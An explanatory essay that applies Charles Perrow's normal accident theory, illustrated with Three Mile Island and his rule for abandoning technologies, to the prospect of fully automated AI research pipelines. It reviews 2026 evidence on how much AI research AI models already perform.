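# Perrow's Case for Abandoning Catastrophic Technologies, Applied to Automated AI Research

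## What normal accidents are and what automated AI research is

Normal accident theory explains why certain technological systems, above all nuclear power plants, must occasionally have serious accidents that nobody foresaw. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and gave his full account in *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999). The book covers reactors, chemical plants, aircraft, ships and other hazardous technologies, a few of which Perrow thought society should give up. Automated AI research is AI research and development done by AI systems, which choose, code, run and judge the experiments that lead to better AI systems.

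### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's theory rests on two properties of a system. One is interactive complexity, which means that the system's parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see or understand at the time. Its opposite is linearity. An assembly line is linear because a failure in the middle does not combine in a surprising way with a failure near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is less linear, because trouble in one stage can turn up somewhere that looks unrelated. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow lists the signs of a complex system, including parts packed close together, single components that serve several others, feedback loops, instruments that measure only indirectly, and processes that the operators do not fully understand.

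A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Its steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and there is only one way to make the product. Spare equipment and safety margins have to be built in from the start, because nobody will have time to improvise them. A university, by contrast, is loosely coupled. Another teacher can take a sick colleague's class, and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision.

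Both properties come in degrees. Even the most complex systems consist mainly of linear interactions. A *Book Review* written for an Ohio University course estimates that perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear in a complex system, compared with 99 percent in a linear one, so the complex system has ten times as many interactions that could produce a surprise. Since a system can have either property without the other, Perrow plots them as two axes of a chart, with a different sort of system in each corner.

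| | Mostly linear | More complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loosely coupled** | Post office, most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms |

When a dam breaks, nobody can stop the water, but anyone can understand that a component failed. Universities constantly produce surprises, and even value them, but they have time to absorb them. Nuclear plants also produce surprises, but without enough time to absorb them. Perrow's chart puts research firms near universities, but it dates from 1984, when people did all the research.

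### Why some accidents are built in

Perrow's argument starts from the observation that anything can fail. He lists six kinds of things that do: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment. Engineers provide a backup for each failure they can think of, but they cannot think of every combination of failures. Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves, and a thousand valves make 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible triples, without counting the pumps, gauges and people. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless. Designers can safely ignore them in a linear system, where the parts don't affect each other, but in a complex system they cannot tell which ones to ignore.

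Encyclopedia.com's article *Normal Accidents* gives an example of two failures that would each be a nuisance alone: one component fails and starts a fire, and another fails and silences the fire alarm.

Tight coupling then takes away the chance to recover. The operators face something no procedure describes, they have to act before they understand it, and what they do may make it worse. More safety equipment helps with the failures it was meant for, but it also adds parts that can fail. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, an advisory committee had insisted on a piece of zirconium sheet as a safety device, and it was not on the blueprints. It came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

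Perrow also doubted that one organisation could combine central command with local discretion. Fast, tightly coupled processes need central command and drilled responses, but when interactions are puzzling, the people on the spot need to be free to work out what is going on.

Perrow calls an accident "normal" if it arises from the system's makeup, even if it is rare. As *Normal Accidents* puts it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Perrow sometimes overstates this by writing as if complexity and coupling will inevitably produce an accident. One commentary, *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, objects that some small failures also have to coincide. The claim is easier to defend as one about long periods of time. If the chance of a serious system accident is one in a thousand per plant per year, a single plant will probably run for its whole life without one. A hundred plants running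 for thirty years have about a 95 percent chance of at least one, assuming the risks are independent, and nobody can say beforehand where it will happen or what it will look like.

### Three Mile Island

The reactor that failed had two loops of water. High-pressure water in the primary loop carried heat from the nuclear core to the secondary loop, where the water turned to steam and drove a turbine.

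At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the main pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* leaves open whether the cause was mechanical or electrical. Perrow's earlier article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), traces it to a faulty valve that let water into the equipment for purifying the loop. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. But nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat for days after the chain reaction stops, and that heat had to be removed.

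Emergency pumps started up to take over, but they had no effect because two valves on their pipes were shut. Workers had closed the valves during maintenance two days before and had not reopened them. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown that the valves were shut. The operators took eight minutes to find out.

With the heat trapped, pressure in the primary loop rose and a relief valve opened to let some of it off, which was also correct. The valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to pour out of the reactor.

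The fourth failure involved an indicator light. The plant had installed the light after an earlier failure of the same valve, to show the valve's position, but the cheap version it chose showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, so the light indicated "closed" once that signal was received.

The operators' next step made sense given what they could see. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge because it was always full in normal operation. They relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the primary loop. With the valve stuck open, that level was rising while the core was losing water. The operators had been trained to avoid completely filling the pressurizer, which can wreck pipes and pumps, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes,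 and more than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes. Over half the core melted. Perrow thinks the whole core could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident hadn't looked at the problem afresh and recognized what was wrong.

The harm outside the plant was very small. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects.

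People have argued ever since about whose fault it was. The President's Commission on the accident mainly blamed the operators. Consultants to the NRC blamed the equipment design, the way the control room presented information, the procedures and the training. Perrow concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators", a line that *High reliability organizations* (2019) picks out as typical of his book.

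A sceptic can reply that this accident was avoidable, and much of the evidence is in Perrow's own article. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling water. They avoided a serious accident because the reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built both reactors, wrote memos urging a warning to every plant with this equipment, but the memos were still circulating within the company when the Three Mile Island accident happened. An engineer at another utility had also described the same sequence of events in a report that reached the NRC sixteen months before the accident.

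Perrow answers that such warnings stand out only afterwards. The NRC was receiving about 2,000 event reports a year, and some of the company's own experts feared the opposite mistake, a flooded pressurizer. When the company finally sent out new instructions, they proved dangerous at another plant within months and had to be changed back to something close to the old ones. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the people involved were fools, but a weaker defence of the claim that the accident was unforeseeable, because one person did foresee it. The safer reading is that nobody in a position to act on the warning could recognise it in time.

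### Accidents, incidents and ordinary failures

Perrow uses "accident" more narrowly than most people do. He divides a plant into four levels: parts (a valve), units (a steam generator), subsystems (the secondary loop) and the system itself. He calls damage an accident only if it reaches a subsystem or the whole system, and otherwise calls it an incident.

Perrow then divides accidents by how their failures are connected. In a component failure accident, the failures follow one another in a sequence that the designers anticipated. In a system accident, or normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. System accidents are rare. American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year at the time of the book. Perrow estimated that a tenth of them described accidents and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, almost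 none of which hurt anyone.

Most of the famous disasters were not system accidents. Perrow examined the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and concluded in *Accidents, Normal* that none of them truly qualified, because in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes. The theory covers the accidents that would remain if everybody did their job well, which are only part of what goes wrong with dangerous technology.

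### How a frontier model is made

"Frontier model" is the AI industry's name for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies make them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Building one takes roughly six steps, and developers often go back and forth between them.

AI research begins with an idea, such as that a different mix of training data or a change in the training method would give a better model. Someone writes the code to try it and runs an experiment, usually on a small model because computing power (or "compute") is expensive. Ideas that do well go into a full training run, in which large clusters of chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers while staff watch for crashes and other faults. Developers then test what the finished model can do and evaluate its alignment, meaning how well its aims and behaviour match what its developers and users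 intend. Finally, someone decides whether to release it.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides this labour between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas should get compute. Research engineers write the code, keep the experiments running and fix what breaks. The report, based on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also found that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. A model may therefore be helping to build its successor before anyone has decided whether to release the model to the public.

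### From tools to a closed loop

AI can take over these steps to very different degrees, which are named below. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and proposes rating each from 0 (AI is not used) to 5 (AI does it alone). The first four levels below follow that scale, and the last two concern the whole process.

1. AI is a tool. It looks things up or speeds up parts of a task, and people do the work (Epoch's ratings 1 and 2).
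2. AI collaborates. It does large chunks under close direction, and people make the decisions and join the pieces together (3).
3. AI leads. It completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves (4).
4. AI is autonomous at a task, doing it from start to finish with little or no human involvement (5).
5. The loop closes. AI systems start most of the work themselves, and people set the general direction and step in when something looks wrong.
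6. The pipeline is fully automated. AI systems carry out every step from idea to trained successor, and no human decision is needed along the way.

The difference between rungs 4 and 6 is easy to miss. A company could automate most of Epoch AI's sixty-odd tasks and still have people choose what to work on and whether to go ahead with a training run. Epoch AI also counts such judgement calls as tasks, including whether to scale up a particular training recipe, so the pipeline is not fully automated as long as people make any of them.

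Usage is looser in the industry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a set of adoption steps by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own). At step 4 the loop is "fully closed" and AI starts most of the agents, but people still "steer by intent and monitor by exception". That is rung 5, because humans make some of the decisions, even if they make few and know little about what the agents have been doing. Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3 and said it was trying to move up.

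Anthropic applies Epoch's scale to its own AI research. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs. Bodkin and colleagues report that in August Claude, the company's AI model, led 26 percent of the work, and more than 90 percent was at "collaborates" or higher. They caution that the definition of "leads" requires a person to approve the output, and people can approve things they do not understand. Anthropic's post treats the oversight of AI agents as a separate measurement, which seems right, since the scale records who does the work and gives little indication of how well people oversee it.

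### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones. A fully automated pipeline makes this possible but does not guarantee it. One complete cycle without human decisions produces one successor, which might be no better at AI research than the model that built it. The process is recursive only if the improvement from each cycle feeds into the next.

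Even then, capabilities might level off. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total can never exceed twice the first improvement. If improvements stay the same size or grow, the total has no such limit. Toner and colleagues found that experts disagree about which course is more likely. Some expect an "explosion", in which each gain speeds up the next. Others expect a "fizzle", in which capabilities level off even as research becomes more automated.

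Still others doubt that full automation will come at all, because some tasks will be hard to automate and will slow down the rest. If AI did nine-tenths of the work a hundred times faster and people did the last tenth at the old speed, research would go only about nine times faster. Or progress may keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Workshop participants did not agree on a way to tell in advance which of these views is right.

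The term causes some confusion because it is used in two senses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that could design and develop its own successor entirely on its own, and states that "we are not there yet". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has used it for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and says that this is already starting to happen at Anthropic and elsewhere. Both statements can be true, because Amodei's definition includes a process that still involves many people.

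The question is whether a fully automated pipeline, in which AI systems design and train their successors without any human decisions, is the kind of technology Perrow thought society should abandon.

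## Perrow's rule for abandoning, restricting or tolerating a technology

Perrow wanted to abandon only some complex, tightly coupled technologies. In the last chapter of *Normal Accidents*, he sorted the technologies he had studied into three groups: those to abandon, those to restrict and those to tolerate. He used two measures. The first is net catastrophic potential, the harm that accidents in the technology could do. *Book Review* notes that this covers component failures as well as system accidents, so a technology can score badly even if its accidents are not "normal" ones. The second is the cost of alternatives, which is what society would have to pay to get the same benefits another way. Perrow plotted the technologies on these two axes and drew curves to separate the three groups.

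| Verdict | Position on the chart | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| **Abandon** | High potential for catastrophe, cheap alternatives | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power |
| **Restrict** | Somewhat lower potential, or dearer alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| **Tolerate and improve** | Low potential, costly alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, aviation, dams, mining |

This chart is separate from his chart of complexity and coupling. Chemical plants, for example, are both complex and tightly coupled, yet Perrow would keep them.

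Neither axis has units, and Perrow admitted that his placements were impressionistic. He did not count operators' deaths. He treated more than 100 deaths among passengers and other users as a catastrophe, and he thought a threshold of 200 would give the same results.

### Why each technology went where it did

Perrow worried that nuclear weapons might kill millions of people by accident. The 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* describes a false alarm that began with a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents. The American warning system constantly sent its command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. The chip changed zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and it took almost three minutes to establish that the alarm was false.

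Perrow also made the odd counterpoint, noted by Collins in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, that these weapons systems fail so readily that too few parts may work at once to produce an accidental catastrophe. He still put them in the worst corner of the chart. That placement requires the alternative to have few drawbacks, and anyone who believes that nuclear deterrence has prevented a major war will think the alternative has very serious ones.

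Perrow feared a nuclear power accident that would contaminate a populated region for generations. He thought solar power and safer coal plants could replace nuclear reactors. He expected the switch to cause serious economic disruption, but thought this disruption might be better than the accident.

Society can't do without ships, so Perrow proposed restricting only some marine transport, mainly of toxic or explosive cargo. Di Lieto (2025), in *pilotage risk management to a precautionary approach*, recalls that Perrow described shipping as an "error-inducing system". The wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* is an example. Its captain had to catch the high tide at a Welsh port or wait five days, so he took a short cut through the Scilly Islands at full speed. He met fishing boats and turned too late, and the tanker spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Safety equipment may not help much when the pressure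 to save time is that strong. Collins cites radar, which encouraged ships to speed through fog they would once have crept through, and so produced a new kind of collision.

Perrow thought an accident with recombinant DNA (genes moved from one organism into another) could be as bad as a nuclear one. A new organism might interact with its surroundings in ways that nobody expected and scientists could hardly trace afterwards. He called for restriction rather than abandonment because the expected benefits were large enough to justify some risk. Companies replied that strict rules would let Japan take the market. Perrow answered that the public would get the same benefits whether it bought the products from Japanese or American firms.

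The tolerated technologies correct themselves to some degree, and Perrow thought modest efforts could improve them further. Airlines lose money when planes crash. Pilots and controllers sent more than 4,000 reports a year to a confidential safety system, and Perrow wished that nuclear power and shipping had a similar one. Mining accidents mostly kill miners. He saw few surprising interactions in them and blamed haste, careless management and the danger of the work. Dams fail in ways that engineers understand and could prevent. The chemical industry was mature and had strong financial reasons to avoid explosions. Its deadliest explosion, in Germany in 1921, had killed 550 people, and Perrow expected the industry's worst accidents to kill hundreds.

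The book came out in 1984. That December, the gas leak at Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, according to Perrow's later entry *Accidents, Normal*. He had underestimated the catastrophic potential of chemical plants by a factor of roughly ten. *Accidents, Normal* lists chemical plants with nuclear plants and genetic engineering as systems that society might shrink, move away from cities or in some cases shut down.

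Dams are also a difficult case for Perrow's rule. The same entry gives a death toll of 3,000 for Italy's Vaiont dam disaster, and the failure of China's Banqiao dam in 1975 killed about 26,000 people by the official count. These deaths all count toward net catastrophic potential, because it includes ordinary component failures. Perrow can still tolerate dams, but only if the alternatives are expensive or engineers actually prevent most of the failures they know how to prevent.

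### The argument in steps

Perrow's case for abandoning a technology comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The technology is so complex and tightly coupled that serious accidents are inevitable sooner or later.
2. Some of those accidents would be catastrophic.
3. No redesign, training or better management would remove them.
4. Society can get the benefits another way at a bearable cost, or the benefits are too small to justify the risk.
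5. So society should give the technology up.

Premises 1 and 3 are empirical, although evidence about them may take decades to come in. Premise 2 is mostly empirical, since physics and geography determine what an accident could do, but people have to decide how many deaths make a catastrophe. Premise 4 combines a factual question about what a substitute would cost with a value judgment about whether that cost is bearable.

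The conclusion also depends on a value judgment that the list leaves out, which is that it is wrong to expose people to a catastrophe for benefits available elsewhere. Someone could accept all four premises and still think that cheaper electricity was worth one terrible accident in a million years.

There is also a gap between premises 1 and 2. Even if accidents are inevitable and some possible accidents would be catastrophic, a catastrophe might never happen. Perrow himself later stressed this. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 US chemical releases over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None became a catastrophe, because a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind, people living nearby and a failure to warn them. This record offers only limited reassurance, because 17 releases without a catastrophe are compatible with a one-in-six chance of catastrophe each time.

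Physics partly supports premise 3 for nuclear power, because no fission design can eliminate the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown. Perrow accepted, however, that engineers could build more forgiving reactors. American designs were scaled-up versions of submarine reactors, and Canada's were reportedly safer and less efficient. Perrow's doubt that an organisation can combine central command with local discretion also supports the premise, though researchers who study highly reliable organisations dispute this doubt. In *Accidents, Normal* he was less categorical, conceding that people might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable.

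If premise 3 fails, so does the conclusion, and the sensible course is to redesign the technology. Perrow allowed for this in *Normal Accidents*, which closes with three instructions for different systems: "abandon this", "redesign this" and "regulate this". His later entry adds the option of sharply reducing a system's scale. This had become his main strategy by the time he wrote *The Next Catastrophe*, a later book on disasters. *Risky business*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes his advice to "reduce the size of the targets", so that less harm follows when something goes wrong.

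### Why Perrow distrusted risk assessment

Perrow thought two technologies could differ in risk even if their expected death tolls were the same. Risk assessors usually multiply the probability of an accident by the harm it would do. By this method, a technology that kills one person every year is as risky as one with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, because the expected toll of each is one death a year.

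First, Perrow doubted the assessors' probabilities, because nobody has long experience of a new technology and assessors must base their estimates on models. The Rasmussen study of reactor safety found core melts virtually impossible a few years before the Three Mile Island accident. *Book Review* adds an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the *Challenger* inquiry. NASA managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers who worked on the shuttle put it at one in 100 or 200. NASA went on to lose two shuttles in 135 flights.

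Perrow also objected to counting deaths as if they were all interchangeable. Fifty deaths on a state's roads over a holiday weekend leave fifty bereaved families in communities that are otherwise intact, whereas fifty deaths in a town of a hundred people destroy the town.

It also matters who takes the risk and who profits. Skiers choose their risk and have some control over it, whereas people who live near a chemical dump have neither choice nor control, and a company may be making money by exposing them. Cost-benefit analysis ignores how wealth is distributed. In an example Perrow borrowed from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, a programme that only moved money from rich to poor would appear to have costs and no benefits.

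Perrow's last complaint was that experts solve problems faster and better than other people but are more likely to pose the wrong problem. An assessor who is good at counting will compare nuclear power and coal by deaths per megawatt. Perrow preferred to ask about the communities a rare catastrophe would destroy and the land it would contaminate.

These are good reasons to distrust a precise number, but we still need probabilities. The Cato Institute's *What to Do about "Unknown Risks"* takes the opposing view that a risk is a statement of probability. Every estimate relies on a model, and every model is wrong, but some are useful. Perrow also relied on a model when he inferred from a system's structure that it would have accidents.

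### Social rationality and the four classes of victims

Surveys in the 1970s and 1980s found that the public feared nuclear power much more than experts did, and many experts concluded that the public was irrational. Perrow distinguished three kinds of rationality. Economists and engineers aim for "absolute rationality", which relies on calculation. Psychologists describe "limited rationality", in which people take mental shortcuts and make mistakes. Perrow defended "social and cultural rationality", by which most people live. People think in different ways, need one another's skills, and care about things that a calculation leaves out.

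One of Perrow's examples is the public's reaction to Three Mile Island. Experts could say that this was the one accident to expect in 300 years and that it had merely come early, but people wondered whether it was the first of many. Simple arithmetic supports their suspicion. Suppose critics expect an accident every ten years, and a citizen thinks the experts are nine times as likely to be right as the critics. An accident within the first ten years has about a 3 percent chance if the experts are right and about 63 percent if the critics are. After such an accident, the citizen should think the critics are about twice as likely to be right as the experts.

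Perrow also drew on a study in which the company Decision Research and a group at Clark University had people rate thirty activities. Experts and the public agreed about which activities were dreaded, unfamiliar or potentially catastrophic, but disagreed about which were risky overall. The experts' ratings of overall risk tracked the number of deaths, while the best predictor of the public's ratings was "dread", a cluster that included lack of control, potential for catastrophe, unfair distribution of the risk and danger to future generations. Perrow thought these were sensible things to care about.

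Perrow went too far, though, when he argued that society should avoid a technology that arouses even mistaken fears, because the fears themselves are real. By that standard, a successful scare campaign would justify abandoning a vaccine. He later warned that people can easily stir up unwarranted fears when risky systems multiply.

Perrow divided victims into four classes because he was concerned with who bears a risk. First-party victims are the operators. Second-party victims are other workers and users, such as a ship's passengers. Third-party victims are bystanders, and fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations. From each class to the next, the number of people at risk generally grows, their compensation shrinks and the risk becomes harder to know. Operators accept some danger when they take the job and are paid for it, while future generations have not agreed to any. *Accidents,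 Normal* therefore ranks the risks to operators as the most bearable and those to future generations as the least. *Beyond Body Counts*, a review that finds some of the book's arguments unconvincing, agrees that nuclear risks are potentially catastrophic partly because most victims would be third parties.

### Nuclear power as a test

The main argument against Perrow's verdict on nuclear power is its safety record in the four decades since 1984. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, in *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (2020), estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power 0.03. A large power station takes six or seven weeks to produce a terawatt-hour. At these rates, a large coal station kills around 190 people a year, mostly through air pollution, and a nuclear station of the same size kills about one person every four years.

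The estimate for nuclear power depends on how many people Chernobyl killed. The explosion and radiation sickness killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three worst-affected countries, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. A report for the Greens in the European Parliament projected 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at Fukushima. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from that accident and more than 2,000 to the evacuation and its aftermath.

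Nuclear power has a lower death rate than coal even on the higher estimates of Chernobyl's toll. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours of electricity. If Chernobyl eventually kills 60,000 people, nuclear power's death rate rises to about 0.6 per terawatt-hour, about a fortieth of coal's.

Perrow replied that he defined the problem as one of "potential consequences, not observed ones". A good safety record is weak evidence of safety if the disaster in question is rare. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Normal Accidents Quotes*, he wrote that nuclear power had not had "enough time to express itself". At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), fewer than 35 of them from plants the size of Three Mile Island.

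The statistics support him on this point. If reactors run for some number of reactor-years without a core melt, one can be 95 percent confident that the yearly rate per reactor is below about three divided by that number. Five hundred reactor-years without a melt would show only that the rate was below about one in 170, and thirty-five only that it was below about one in 12. Confidence does grow with experience, and *Science and Its Limits*, an essay on the regulator's dilemma, said that by the year 2000 a record without core melts would provide a real test of the calculated probabilities.

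The nuclear industry has now passed 20,000 reactor-years of operation, and five large power reactors have suffered severe core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Perrow was right to expect more serious accidents, which some experts had wrongly thought virtually impossible.

In an article on Fukushima for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Perrow (2011) repeated his view that some complex systems with catastrophic potential are "just too dangerous to exist", because no human effort can make them safe. He also wrote that recent disasters are full of failed regulation and ignored warnings, which makes them weaker evidence for normal accident theory. Perrow did not count Chernobyl as a true system accident, and better flood defences would probably have prevented the meltdowns at Fukushima. He can answer that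 the potential for catastrophe includes preventable accidents, and that organisations keep failing to prevent them. That is a reasonable argument for abandonment, but it relies on human carelessness and does not show that a well-run plant must eventually have a catastrophic accident.

Other critics deny that reactors are tightly coupled in the sense that matters for Perrow's argument. Beckmann, an early defender of nuclear power, argued that reactor accidents unfold slowly. The industry had flown in teams of experts within hours of the start of the accident at Three Mile Island, and he contrasted this with how quickly an oil tanker can blow up. The delay helped to protect people outside the plant, but it was too short to save the reactor.

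To have been as deadly as coal, nuclear power would have had to kill about 2.5 million people, or half a million for each of the five reactors. Chernobyl's reactor had no containment building and burned in the open for days, so it probably came close to the worst that a single reactor can do. Even the estimate of 60,000 deaths from the accident is far below half a million.

A larger accident is possible where a lot of fuel is stored together. About a decade before Fukushima, *Accidents, Normal* objected that there was no engineering need to put pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear plants, "ready to go off like radioactive sparklers" after a power failure. The fuel pools were one of the main worries during the Fukushima accident. The head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case in which people up to 250 kilometres away, including those in Tokyo, might have had to leave. Such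 an evacuation would have been a catastrophe by almost any standard, but it is much less clear that it would have killed as many people as coal does.

Perrow's real mistake about nuclear power was to underestimate the cost of alternatives. He studied accidents, but a coal plant pollutes even when it is working properly. *Book Review* points out that his definition of high-risk systems therefore leaves out the main harm from burning fossil fuels. He should have counted that harm in the cost of alternatives, but he gave it little weight there. Its victims are the ones he most wanted to protect, since the people who breathe the smoke are bystanders and those who will live with a warmer climate are mostly future generations.

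Whether to abandon nuclear power depends heavily on what replaces it. If coal does, abandonment kills people, and only someone who puts a very high value on avoiding lost towns and contaminated land could recommend it. Solar power, which Perrow also proposed, and wind power have death rates about as low as nuclear power's on Ritchie's figures. If they can replace nuclear power, the choice depends on their cost and reliability, and abandonment becomes much easier to defend.

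### Ranking technologies without probabilities

Perrow still has to explain how he can rank technologies by the harm they could do without saying how likely that harm is. Imagine two technologies that could each kill a million people, one about once a century and the other about once in a million years. Their potential for harm is the same, but few people would treat them alike. Almost anything could also conceivably cause a catastrophe, since even a bakery could start a fire that burned down a city.

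Part of Perrow's answer is that complexity and coupling already let us roughly rank technologies by how likely they are to have system accidents. We can know that a nuclear plant is more prone to them than a post office without estimating a probability for either. This ranking is enough to settle the bakery example. But it doesn't help with preventable accidents, or with choosing between a technology that has frequent moderate accidents and one that has rare enormous ones.

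A better answer is that a decision may not need an exact probability. Let C be the number of lives that using the substitute would cost each year, H the number that a catastrophe would cost, and p the yearly chance of the catastrophe. Leaving other harms aside, giving up the technology saves lives on average if

p × H > C, which is the same as p > C / H.

If the substitute would cause 100 additional deaths a year and the catastrophe would kill a million people, the threshold is one in 10,000. If experts' estimates of p range from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, they don't need to resolve their disagreement, because every estimate is above the threshold. When the potential harm is vast and the substitute has almost no drawbacks, even a very small probability of catastrophe is enough to justify abandoning the technology. Perrow recommended abandonment for technologies in this corner of the chart.

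The formula multiplies probability by harm, as risk assessors do, so Perrow could use this answer only by accepting part of a method he attacked. He would have to take probability into account, but he could still give more weight to bystanders, future generations and the loss of whole communities instead of counting all deaths equally. Those weights would raise H and lower the threshold.

Perrow might instead choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. This rule needs no probabilities, but it ignores the cost of the safer option, which is one of his two measures, and it would probably require him to abandon dams and DNA research as well. His chart makes more sense as a rough version of the threshold calculation. It works well for technologies deep in one corner, but it cannot settle cases near the curves, where a modest change in the estimated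 probability would change the verdict.

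## Whether AI research pipelines are complex and tightly coupled

Perrow's first premise requires a technology to be both complex and tightly coupled. No company had a fully automated AI research pipeline in late 2026, so the evidence has to come from partly automated ones. This evidence deserves more weight the closer those pipelines are to full automation.

### How much of the research AI does

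By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to figures the company published in June. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity.

Research also requires deciding what to try next, and Anthropic tested Claude on this using its researchers' past work. Staff picked 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. They showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It chose the step from the model Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Anthropic's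 best model of five months earlier.

The choice of cases favors the models, because every researcher in the sample had taken a wrong turn. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If ordinary research were an even mix of the two kinds of moments, Claude would win about 42 percent of the time, but the real mix is unknown.

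Jaffe and Sherburn made a fairer comparison in *TasteVal* (2026). They wrote eight new AI research tasks and recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts and the models only proposed experiments and interpreted results. The same coding agent did all the programming, so coding skill made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, which means it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

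The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also set the problems themselves and chose ones with quick, clear feedback, which much research lacks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement without such feedback by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and comparing their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher.

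*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave models a whole research project, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Two newer models failed to match the human method even though they had probably come across it in their training data, so the models evidently had trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

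The test covers a single method, and Epoch AI chose one that had already succeeded. Most human researchers would probably also fail to invent something equally good on the same budget. The result is strong evidence that models cannot yet do this reliably, but weaker evidence that they are far behind a typical researcher.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, looks at the process as a whole in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised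 if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The published part of the case relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

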